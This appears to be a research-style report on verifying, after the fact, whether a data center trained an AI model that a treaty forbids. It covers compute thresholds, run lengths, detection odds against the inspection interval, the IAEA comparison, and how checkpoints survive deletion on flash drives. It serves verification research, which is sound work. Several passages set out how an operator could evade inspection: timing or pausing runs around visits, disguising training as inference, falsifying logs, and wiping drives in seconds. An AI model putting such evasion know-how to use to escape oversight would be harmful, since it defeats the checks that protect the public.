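# Evidence of past AI training: what survives until inspectors arrive

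## What inspectors would need to learn about past training

After-the-fact verification of AI training means trying to establish, from evidence inspectors examine later, whether a data center's operator trained an AI model that an agreement forbids. It is needed when inspectors visit periodically instead of staying on site. During a visit they can count the chips and see what the machines are doing, but a forbidden training run may have ended weeks earlier. The machines may since have returned to answering customers' questions, which the agreement allows, and the finished model may be stored on a few drives in another building. What inspectors can still learn depends on what evidence the run left behind and how much of it the operator has removed or altered.

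No states have yet concluded such an agreement. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would have better grounds to believe that the other keeps its commitments.

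### Training runs and compute thresholds

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer's software repeatedly runs data through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes far too much arithmetic for one machine, so developers spread it over thousands of accelerators, which are chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, built for AI computation. In each iteration, every accelerator processes its own share of the data, and then the accelerators exchange results so that they all continue from the same weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power use high during the computation and lower during the exchange.

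Hardware fails during long runs, so developers save checkpoints from which a run can resume. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the optimizer state, which is the running statistics that the training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to free accelerators, normally records when each job began and ended. Once training is over, the operator can use the same accelerators to answer requests with the model (inference), so the presence of accelerators is not evidence of training.

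Agreements and laws on AI usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ansari gives three reasons for regulating computation: large runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Their draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It caps further training of an existing model at 10^23. These limits are strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese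 model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties at 10^25.

A fixed number also becomes outdated as better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same amount of computation. The more immediate problem for inspectors is that nobody checks the number. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

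*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The Verifier, a government body or an outside inspectorate, tries to establish whether the other side complies. The Prover is the state or company whose data centers the Verifier examines. Whether the Prover is a state or a company matters a great deal, because a company that breaks the rules has to hide from its own government as well as from inspectors, while a state can give orders to its companies, electricity suppliers and border officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the well-resourced state as the main threat. Evidence that would prove a violation by a company may not be enough to prove one by such a state.

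### Four questions to ask of a trace

A trace is anything a training run leaves behind that an inspector could later examine. Its usefulness depends first on how long it lasts if nobody tries to preserve or destroy it. If software overwrites its logs every month, inspectors who come once a quarter will often find that the logs of a run are gone, even though nobody meant to hide them.

Traces also differ in how quickly an operator can deliberately destroy them. An operator can delete files on its own drives at will, but cannot as easily delete records from a foreign satellite company's archive. Natural decay and deliberate destruction together determine the persistence time, which is how long a trace stays readable after the training run ends. The evidence is useful only if the persistence time is longer than the inspection interval, the time between visits.

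Inspectors must also ask whether the inspected party could falsify the trace. Falsification can be worse than destruction, because inspectors can notice a missing log and ask about it, while a log that disguises a training run as a month of ordinary inference gives them no reason to ask.

The last question is what the trace proves, and here the claims come in degrees:

- *The chips ran.* A high electricity bill supports this much and little more.
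- *The chips trained a model.* This needs a feature that training has and other work lacks, such as the once-a-second rhythm in power use. Even that is imperfect: Kimpson and colleagues warn that a meter detects a periodic schedule and that other loads with a similar cycle will also set it off.
- *The chips trained this model.* Here inspectors need the weights, or a fingerprint of them, together with something that ties them to the machines.

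For all three, a FLOP threshold means that inspectors must also know how much compute the training run used. Baker and colleagues note that training compute depends on the model's architecture and its training data, so inspectors who find the weights but not the data have only part of what they need to calculate it.

The answers depend heavily on why a trace exists and who holds it. Some traces are accidental, arising from physics or from records that people keep for business reasons. Others exist only because an agreement requires them. The inspected party may hold either kind, or someone else may, in which case the trace is a third-party record.

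| | Held by the inspected party | Third-party record |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Leftover checkpoints, scheduler logs, usage counters and wear in the chips | Utility meter readings, satellite images, a cloud provider's billing records |
| **Made for inspection** | Weight snapshots that the chips themselves save, run records that the operator must retain | Fingerprints of records lodged with the Verifier, readings from the Verifier's own meter |

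Records held by an outside party help only if that party is independent. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware configurations and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. But they do not cover a company that trains in its own data center. If the inspected party is a state, a domestic utility or cloud provider may also have little freedom to refuse when the state asks it to change its records.

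### What model development leaves behind

In November 2026, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues published *FALC* (Forensic AI Life Cycle), which catalogues the evidence that each stage in the life of an AI system produces. They compiled the list from academic literature on AI development and stopped when at least three further relevant publications had added nothing to it.

Under model development they list the finished model, intermediate checkpoints, and the base model if the developer started from an existing one. Some companies mark their models, for instance by having them memorize an abnormal data point, and such a mark could connect a file to its maker. The list also includes files that describe the training: the parameters the developer chose, metrics such as the error on test data, the model's code, and the version and configuration of the training framework. Training hardware may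 hold traces of data transfers between machines. If the developer rented the hardware, there will also be contracts, payments and usage logs. The remaining entry covers by-products of speeding up training, such as caches and data files in special formats.

Backups and version histories show the state of a project at a given time. Operating systems record that programs ran and files changed, and these records can survive after other traces of data preparation are gone.

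Staeves and colleagues wrote for criminal investigators, who usually start from a crime and a suspect system. A treaty inspector has no incident to start from and must often support the claim that nobody has used a large data center for a forbidden run since the last visit. The catalogue's questions about model development cover tampering with training parameters, the purpose of a model, memorized content and theft. None concerns whether a run took place or how many FLOP it used.

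The larger omission is the destruction of evidence. Staeves and colleagues leave the decommissioning of systems out of their model because the questions it raises, such as whether deleted data is really gone, belong to anti-forensics, the deliberate frustration of an investigation. They do warn that anti-forensics may have compromised traces from any stage. Under a treaty, deliberate destruction is the central case, since an inspected party that has broken the agreement has every reason to destroy the evidence and may know the date of the next visit.

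The catalogue also leaves out most physical evidence, with no entry for the ageing of chips, electricity use, waste heat or satellite images. Staeves and colleagues tried it on the US inquiry into a crash of one of Uber's self-driving test cars. They could classify all 30 AI-related artifacts in the public file, but none fell under model development, so the trial did not test the part of the catalogue that matters most here.

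They advise starting with ordinary documents, such as audit results and version histories, and analyzing the model itself only as a last resort, because no reliable methods for doing so exist yet. That is sensible in a criminal case, but a determined state can rewrite ordinary documents more easily than almost any other kind of evidence.

Methods for preserving evidence do not close this gap. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends the usual practice for weights and checkpoints, which is to compute a hash (a short cryptographic fingerprint) when collecting the file, store the file so that nobody can alter it, and log every transfer. These steps protect the file only from the moment of collection. If the operator altered it the week before, the hash will match the altered version. The paper also warns that a provider may update or retire a model between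 an incident and the investigation, so that the original system no longer exists.

### Live monitoring and later inspection in current proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It distinguishes checks on chip activity, which catch a prohibited workload while it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations afterwards. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors and five include some form of audit. The audits consist of cryptographic proofs of training and re-runs of declared work to see whether the results match. Both methods require a declaration, so neither can check a training run that the operator kept secret. For secret runs, the proposals rely mainly on people or devices that were present during the run.

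Baker and colleagues offer the most layered scheme. The inspected party declares its computing clusters and their uses, and the Verifier periodically checks that the declarations are accurate and complete. Six largely independent layers of evidence could support the check: security features inside the chips that log their activity; network taps that record data passing between chips; analog sensors that measure quantities such as power; whistleblower programs; interviews with staff; and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance alone. The scheme covers only large-scale activity, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They expect that a violator could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready. They also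 have an advantage in investigating past training, because employees remember a run even if no one installed equipment beforehand.

Most of the technical layers have to be set up in advance. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate, mutually verified data center to run the checks. The power-metering method of Kimpson and colleagues also requires a meter that was recording during the training. It detected at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, though only on simulated data.

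Some designs fall between monitoring and inspection, because a device captures evidence during the run and the Verifier examines it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every data line into and out of a data center to hash the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and compare it with the hashes. The taps guard against the removal of a secret run's results but do not directly prevent the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly includes logging the training data on monitored clusters so that inspectors can review it for prohibited methods.

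Compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe, is the idea closest to a purely retrospective check. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and the Verifier tests the registry, partly by re-running samples of the work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

### A reference facility

How much such a registry must account for depends on the size of the data center. The reference facility is a hypothetical data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. It trains at 40% utilization, meaning that jobs achieve 40% of peak speed in practice, and draws about 1.4 kW per accelerator, including cooling and other overhead.

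These figures are in line with the literature. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which rounds to the figure above, and assume a slightly higher utilization of 50% in their cost estimates. Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, so 1.4 kW is a fairly generous allowance. They also judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW. The reference facility draws about 140 MW, so inspectors would already know it exists and would only be uncertain about its past use.

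At 40% utilization the facility performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 per day. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need roughly 700,000 chip-hours, which is under seven hours on the whole site. The facility has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days, so an operator could account honestly for 99% of them and still have just enough left for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours, nearly the whole month's supply, and even a crude registry would expose it.

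## How long training runs last and how often inspectors could visit

A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole reference facility for about 29 days. Inspectors are more likely to catch such a run in progress if it lasts longer or they visit more often. If they miss it, they must rely on the traces it leaves.

### How long developers train

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated how training time has changed using 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

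A longer list from Epoch AI gives training times for individual models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, published in 2020, for 15 days and GPT-4, published in 2023, for 95 days. After that, the largest runs stopped getting much longer. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 100 days, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B for 89 days, and xAI trained Grok 3 for 90 days. Grok 3 still took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. Some developers with less computing power trained for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B for 180 days, using less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation.

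The largest companies have mostly stopped publishing how long their training runs last. Epoch AI's list has no OpenAI model after GPT-4, no Gemini model after 1.0 Ultra, no Anthropic model, and no model from any developer in 2026. Information about recent runs comes from developers outside the leading group.

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how long pre-training took for the model of the same name. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Microsoft used about 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips for this stage, and reports 51 hours of overhead and a goodput (ideal training time divided by actual time) of 90%. If those 51 hours are the missing 10%, pre-training took about 510 hours, or 21 days.

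Arcee, a US company of about 30 people, pre-trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* gives the cluster size as 2,048 B300 chips and the planned release date as January 2026. The run was not close to the largest of its time, so it is weak evidence of how long the leading companies now train.

### Why very long runs do not pay

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the 1.4-fold yearly growth cannot go on indefinitely. A developer that starts a long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start. A competitor that starts later can use better ones, and may finish on the same day with a better model despite training for less time.

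Suppose the developer must finish by a fixed date T and buys its chips when the run starts, at time S. If chips improve at a constant rate g, the computing speed that a dollar buys at time S is H₀e^(gS), where H₀ is the speed at time zero. The run lasts T − S, so the total computation per dollar is

F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best length for a run is 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year for hardware alone, which makes the best length about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, and adding their growth rate to that of hardware reduces the best length to 1.2 years.

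Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The two rates are then ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30, which sum to 1.40, so the limit is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing as they have, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

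Growing budgets could shorten the limit further, since a developer that waits also has more money to spend. Sevilla and colleagues got 6.5 months when they included budget growth. Epoch AI leaves it out of the newer figure because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to their original article in which budgets grow and developers add chips this way. With the 2022 growth rates, the limit in that case was 10.2 months.

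Critics who compared the argument with 95 past runs found that developers do not seem to decide this way. The chips in those runs were on average about two and a half years out of date, and longer runs delivered more computation per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. New chips also arrive every year or two, so a delay of a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. A developer that buys many chips for a short run can also keep using them afterwards, a benefit left out of the argument. The critics still found most of the upper limits plausible, because the longest run in their sample took six months.

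Researchers at Epoch AI accept that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. They still defend the limit on training length, which they attribute to competition. Sevilla and colleagues had argued from the start that competitors will outclass any laboratory that trains for much longer or shorter than the best length, whether or not anyone calculates that length. Epoch AI does not expect the uneven arrival of new chips to change the conclusion substantially.

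This is a convincing reason not to train for two years, but it does not explain why the largest known runs took about three months. Some runs have exceeded even the limit. OpenAI Five, which plays a video game, took 296 days to train, and DeepMind's DreamerV3 took 272, though both used far less computation than a large language model.

The argument also assumes a race, and an agreement could change the conditions of that race. If the agreement slowed research on algorithms, g would fall and longer runs would become worthwhile. With no algorithmic progress, the hardware rate of 0.30 would put the best length above three years. A state that trains in secret may also accept an inefficient length if it makes the run easier to hide. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the limit when planning their visits. An upper limit is of little help to them anyway, because short runs are the hardest to catch.

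### Larger clusters make a fixed run shorter

The limit concerns the largest runs that developers choose to do. An agreement with a FLOP threshold instead fixes the amount of computation, which takes less time as clusters grow. The reference facility could perform GPT-4's training, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in about 6 days instead of 95. It could complete Microsoft's 21-day pre-training run in about two days.

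A 10^26 FLOP training run that takes 29 days at the reference facility would take about 3 days with ten times the chips. This assumes that utilization stays at 40% on a million chips, which is optimistic because more chips have to exchange results. When Microsoft AI expanded its cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips and changed the model's design, utilization fell from 22% to about 16%, and engineering work raised it only to 20%. But even at half the assumed utilization, the million-chip run would take less than a week.

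Faster chips also shorten training runs. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that the 33-day run would probably have taken two to three months on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips. By then, he said, the field would have moved on to a new generation of models.

Better algorithms also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 29 days to train at the reference facility today would take about 10 days next year and 3 the year after, on the same chips. Inspectors who could enforce a threshold with monthly visits when states sign the agreement may need to visit weekly two years later.

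An operator can also train slowly on a small part of the site. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over a year would need only 8% of the reference facility's chips. The run would be in progress during every visit, but inspectors would have to pick out its 8,000 chips from 100,000.

### What counts as one run

The discussion so far has assumed that a training run has a clear beginning and end. This is a simplification for current models, because developers add several stages of reinforcement learning after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

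Microsoft AI started from one pre-trained model and trained three specialists in parallel: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used the specialists' outputs to train a single model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. An inspector could count this as one run, one run per stage, or a continuing project with no clear end. The choice affects both the total FLOP and D, the length of the run. If each stage counts separately, a developer can keep every stage below a threshold that the stages together would exceed. If all the stages count together, inspectors must connect jobs that ran months apart, possibly in different buildings.

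Reinforcement learning also looks less like training. In the largest such job for MAI-Thinking-1, 4,096 chips generated answers while 768 updated the weights, so more than four-fifths of the chips were doing inference, which is what an operator hiding a training run would claim they were doing.

Experiments also make the boundary of a training run less clear. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research computing spending that went into the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, it was 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went into small-scale experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

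These are shares of spending, with wide margins of error. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs may account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP. If chip time is proportional to spending, and the final run takes the same share as at OpenAI, a 29-day final run would be part of about 300 days of work by the whole reference facility. Inspectors would then have about ten times as much activity to notice, provided the agreement also covers preparatory work. But if the agreement permits experiments, a developer could hide a forbidden run among plenty of similar work. A developer that copies methods from others may also need far less preparation.

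### The chance that a visit finds something

Once an agreement has settled what a run is, the chance of catching one follows from three lengths of time. Let D be the length of the run, P the persistence time of its traces, and I the inspection interval. From the start of the run until the last trace disappears, D + P days pass, and any visit within those days finds either the run or its traces. If visits come every I days and the run starts at a random point between two of them, the probability that at least one visit falls in time is

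min(1, (D + P)/I)

The probability stays at 1 for any period longer than the interval between visits, because such a period always contains a visit. Runs of 29 and 90 days show the effect. A 10^26 FLOP run takes 29 days at the reference facility, and 90 days is typical of the largest runs that companies have disclosed.

| Run length (D) | Persistence time (P) | Visit every 30 days | Visit every 90 days | Visit every 365 days |
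|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 0 | 97% | 32% | 8% |
| 90 days | 0 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 29 days | 180 days | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 100% | 100% | 74% |

Without lasting traces, monthly visits almost always catch the 29-day run, but quarterly visits miss it two times out of three. If traces last half a year, quarterly visits are enough. Detecting the 3-day run on a million accelerators depends almost entirely on traces. Without them, even monthly visits have only a 10% chance of catching it. If traces last 180 days, quarterly visits are certain to catch it and annual visits have a 50% chance.

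The formula assumes that inspectors recognize what they find. Suppose they have only a 50% chance of recognizing the evidence on each visit made while it exists, independently of other visits. For the 90-day run with 180-day traces, annual visits would then succeed 37% of the time instead of 74%. Quarterly visits would still succeed about 88% of the time, because three of them fall within the 270 days. More frequent visits partly make up for evidence that is hard to read, unless inspectors miss it for the same reason each time.

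The assumption that the run starts at a random time is more fragile. An operator that knows the schedule can start the day after a visit, and the traces must then last until the next visit, I − D days after the run ends. The chance of detection becomes either 100% or zero, so every figure below 100% in the table falls to zero. The 90-day run with quarterly visits and no traces becomes a borderline case, since it would end just as the inspectors return.

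The formula also assumes that the run is continuous. Checkpoints let an operator pause the run during a visit and put the chips on permitted work, so inspectors never see it in progress. If the operator does this and P = 0, every figure in the table falls to zero, including those for monthly visits. Random or short-notice visits make both tactics harder, but if the operator can pause quickly enough, only traces that outlast the pause are useful.

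### How often inspectors visit nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a comparable problem in checking that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 glossary defines a material's conversion time as the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb if all the necessary facilities were ready. The agency uses these times to decide how soon inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

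| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unused compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of high-enriched uranium within one month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. For high-enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

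For AI, the closest equivalent of the conversion time is the length of the training run, because the operator has a usable model when the run ends. To detect a violation before then, inspectors would have to visit monthly for the 29-day run and every three days for the 3-day run. Inspectors who arrive after the run can still use traces to show that a violation happened, but by then the operator has a model it can copy.

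Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage over AI inspectors because diverted uranium stays missing from the inventory until someone replaces it. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as one way of hiding the gap. A forbidden training run uses up no chips, so it leaves none missing from an inventory taken afterwards.

Inspectors do not always get the visits they plan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. By March 2026, it had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). If monthly visits under an AI agreement stopped for eight months, inspectors would have about a 12% chance of returning during a 29-day run that started at a random point in the gap. If the run left traces that lasted 180 days, they would have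 an 87% chance of finding either the run or its traces.

The number of inspectors also limits how often they can visit. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field the year before, or four to five days per activity. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has only about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

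Inspecting 100 large AI data centers would take about 400 visits a year if each were visited quarterly and 1,200 if each were visited monthly. If a visit took as long as the average IAEA activity, the monthly schedule would need around 40% of the IAEA's field days, which is expensive but possible. Visits every three days would come to about 12,000 a year, four times the IAEA's total, so it would be simpler to station inspectors permanently at the sites. This has been done before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years.

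Inspectors may be harder to recruit than the number of visits suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The researchers propose using continuous monitoring as the main check and site visits mostly to follow up anomalies.

The IAEA averages about 2.3 verification activities per site a year, or one every 160 days, although it visits sensitive sites more often and others less often. At that interval, inspectors would have about a 2% chance of arriving during a 3-day run, and its traces would have to last 157 days after it ended to make detection certain.

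## Deleted checkpoints and model weights on storage drives

The most direct evidence of a training run is the model it produced and the checkpoints the developer saved along the way. Routine file cleanup may remove much of this evidence before the inspectors' next visit, and an operator that wants to destroy it can act within seconds.

### How much room checkpoints take

A checkpoint's size depends on the number of parameters, or individual weights, in the model. As is usual, *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit number that the chips compute with. It also counts the training software's more precise 32-bit master copy and the optimizer state, which consists of two running averages.

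| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

Published figures fit this rule. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. Newer software needs less. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes storing the two averages in 4 or 2 bytes per parameter instead of 8, and *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts checkpoints to less than half their usual size.

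Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is a rare record of what operators keep. Lablup monitored the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips in 2025. In 55 days it counted 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, mostly 2.2 hours apart. Together they would have taken up about 680 TB, but the storage system grew by only about 510 TB over the same period, mainly from checkpoints, so either the operators deleted some or the system compressed them. Most of the training history was apparently still in storage at the end.

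Larger models make this harder. On the same schedule, a trillion-parameter model would write about 150 TB a day and fill Lablup's entire 2,250 TB system in 15 days. Some developers also save far more often. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's cluster, gives a typical interval of 5 minutes. Over a 29-day run, that produces more than 8,000 checkpoints, or 117,000 TB for a trillion-parameter model, so the developer has to delete nearly all of them during the run.

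Many checkpoints never reach a drive. Han and colleagues designed a system that keeps frequent small updates in the working memory of the server and a neighboring one, and sends full checkpoints to permanent storage less often. Once a full checkpoint is saved, the software discards the older copies in memory. Any copies still in memory are lost when the power goes off.

The finished model is much easier to keep because it needs only the 16-bit weights. A single 61 TB data-center drive could hold thirty copies of a trillion-parameter model.

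### What deletion does on a flash drive

Clusters commonly save checkpoints to flash drives (solid-state drives), which are fast enough not to hold up the training. When someone deletes a file from such a drive, the data disappears in stages:

1. The file system removes the file's name and marks its space as free, which programmers call unlinking. The data itself stays where it was.
2. The operating system sends the drive a list of the addresses that no longer hold anything useful. On older drives with a SATA connection this command is called TRIM. On NVMe drives, the usual type in AI servers, it is called deallocate.
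3. The drive's controller, a small built-in processor, reclaims the space. Flash memory cannot overwrite data in place, and it can only erase a whole block of pages at a time. The controller therefore copies any pages still in use to another block and then erases the old one. This is garbage collection.

Two features of flash drives can leave extra copies of data behind. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of erasures, so the controller spreads writes evenly across the drive (wear leveling). When a program changes a file, the drive writes the new version to fresh pages, and the old version stays in the chips until garbage collection erases it. Drives also have a spare area of flash beyond the advertised capacity, which the operating system cannot address.

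King and Vidas (2011), in *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention*, measured how the TRIM command affects the recovery of deleted data. They ran 144 tests on 15 flash drives and one hard disk under three operating systems. They stored a 650 MB file and a 900 kB file on each drive, deleted the files or formatted the drive, and then tried to read the old data. Only one of the operating systems, Windows 7, sent the TRIM command, and six of the drives supported it. With TRIM, they recovered almost none of the large file from any of the six drives. They recovered none of the small file from three of the drives and up to about a quarter of it from the others. Under Windows XP, which does not send the command, simple deletion left nearly all of both files readable on the same six drives.

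A piece of a checkpoint is usually several gigabytes long, so the large-file result is the relevant one. But King and Vidas read the drives through their normal interface, and the chips may still hold data that the controller no longer returns. In the same year, Wei, Grupp and colleagues took drives apart and read the chips directly for *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, using equipment that cost $1,000 to build. The drives had 6% to 25% spare area. After writing 1,000 small files to one drive, the researchers found up to 16 leftover copies of some of them.

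They then tested ways of erasing the drives. Eight of the 12 had a built-in command for wiping the whole drive. One of the eight encrypted its data, so they could not tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four carried it out reliably and two did so only under certain conditions. The last returned a success message but left all its data intact. Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, although one drive still held about 1% of the data after twenty passes. Overwriting single files was much less reliable. They tried 13 published methods and recovered between 4% and 75% of the files' contents.

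This last result is the most useful for inspectors because an operator that erases only the files of a forbidden run may leave fragments of them in the drive's chips. To be safe, the operator has to wipe whole drives, and it loses any permitted data it hasn't first moved elsewhere.

### Whether the old results hold for data-center drives

The drives in those experiments were small and are now fifteen years old, and newer measurements are scarce. Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023), in *SSD Forensic*, tested three 64 GB drives with TRIM switched on, and copied their contents one minute, one hour and 12 hours after deleting the files. On two of the drives, every file was corrupt within the first minute. On the third, 22 of 30 files between 100 MB and 2 GB were still intact after 12 hours. Files above 5 GB were corrupt on all three drives, and formatting left nothing to recover. The study counted a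 file as corrupt if its hash had changed, so a corrupt file could still contain long stretches of the original. It left high-capacity industrial drives and longer waits to future work.

Current NVMe drives still erase in blocks, level wear and have spare area, so leftover copies must still occur, but these drives are better than older ones at removing them on command. When Wei and colleagues ran their tests, a command for erasing every block, including the spare area, existed only in a draft standard, and none of their 12 drives supported it. Such commands are now standard on data-center drives. Manufacturers may still implement them badly, but inspectors cannot rely on this, because a state could test for it by buying a few drives of each model, wiping them and reading the chips, as Wei and colleagues did.

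How long data survives ordinary deletion depends largely on whether the drive receives the deallocate command. Hadi and colleagues write that TRIM has no effect on drives in RAID arrays (groups of drives that act as one) or in network storage. Some current storage software passes the command on, so inspectors would need to know how the operator has configured the cluster. If the drives receive the command and are busy, deleted checkpoints probably last for minutes to days. If they don't receive it and little new data is written, for example because the machines have gone back to inference, remnants could last for months. These estimates are based on how the drives work, because the published experiments covered only 12 hours and used much smaller drives.

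### How fast an operator can erase everything

An operator that fears an inspection will wipe its drives rather than wait for garbage collection. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in final form in September 2025, is the standard American advice on how to do this. It distinguishes three levels of wiping. Clearing a drive prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory equipment, but can leave the drive usable. Destroying the drive also makes recovery infeasible, and leaves the drive unusable.

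The guidelines exist to keep secrets from leaking, so they rank methods mainly by how thorough they are. For inspectors, the time each method takes matters just as much, because it determines how much warning the operator needs.

| Method | Time for a 61 TB flash drive | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic erase (deleting the encryption key) | Less than a second | Encrypted data that nobody can read without the key |
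| Block erase (the controller erases all the flash) | Usually seconds to minutes | Nothing, if the manufacturer implemented it correctly |
| Overwriting at 5 GB per second | About 3.4 hours | Old data in the spare area |
| Physical destruction | Minutes for each drive, plus handling | Debris, and a gap in the inventory |

The figure for cryptographic erase comes from the July 2025 draft, in which Chandramouli and Hibbard say that the process typically takes a fraction of a second. The figure for overwriting is the drive's capacity divided by its write speed.

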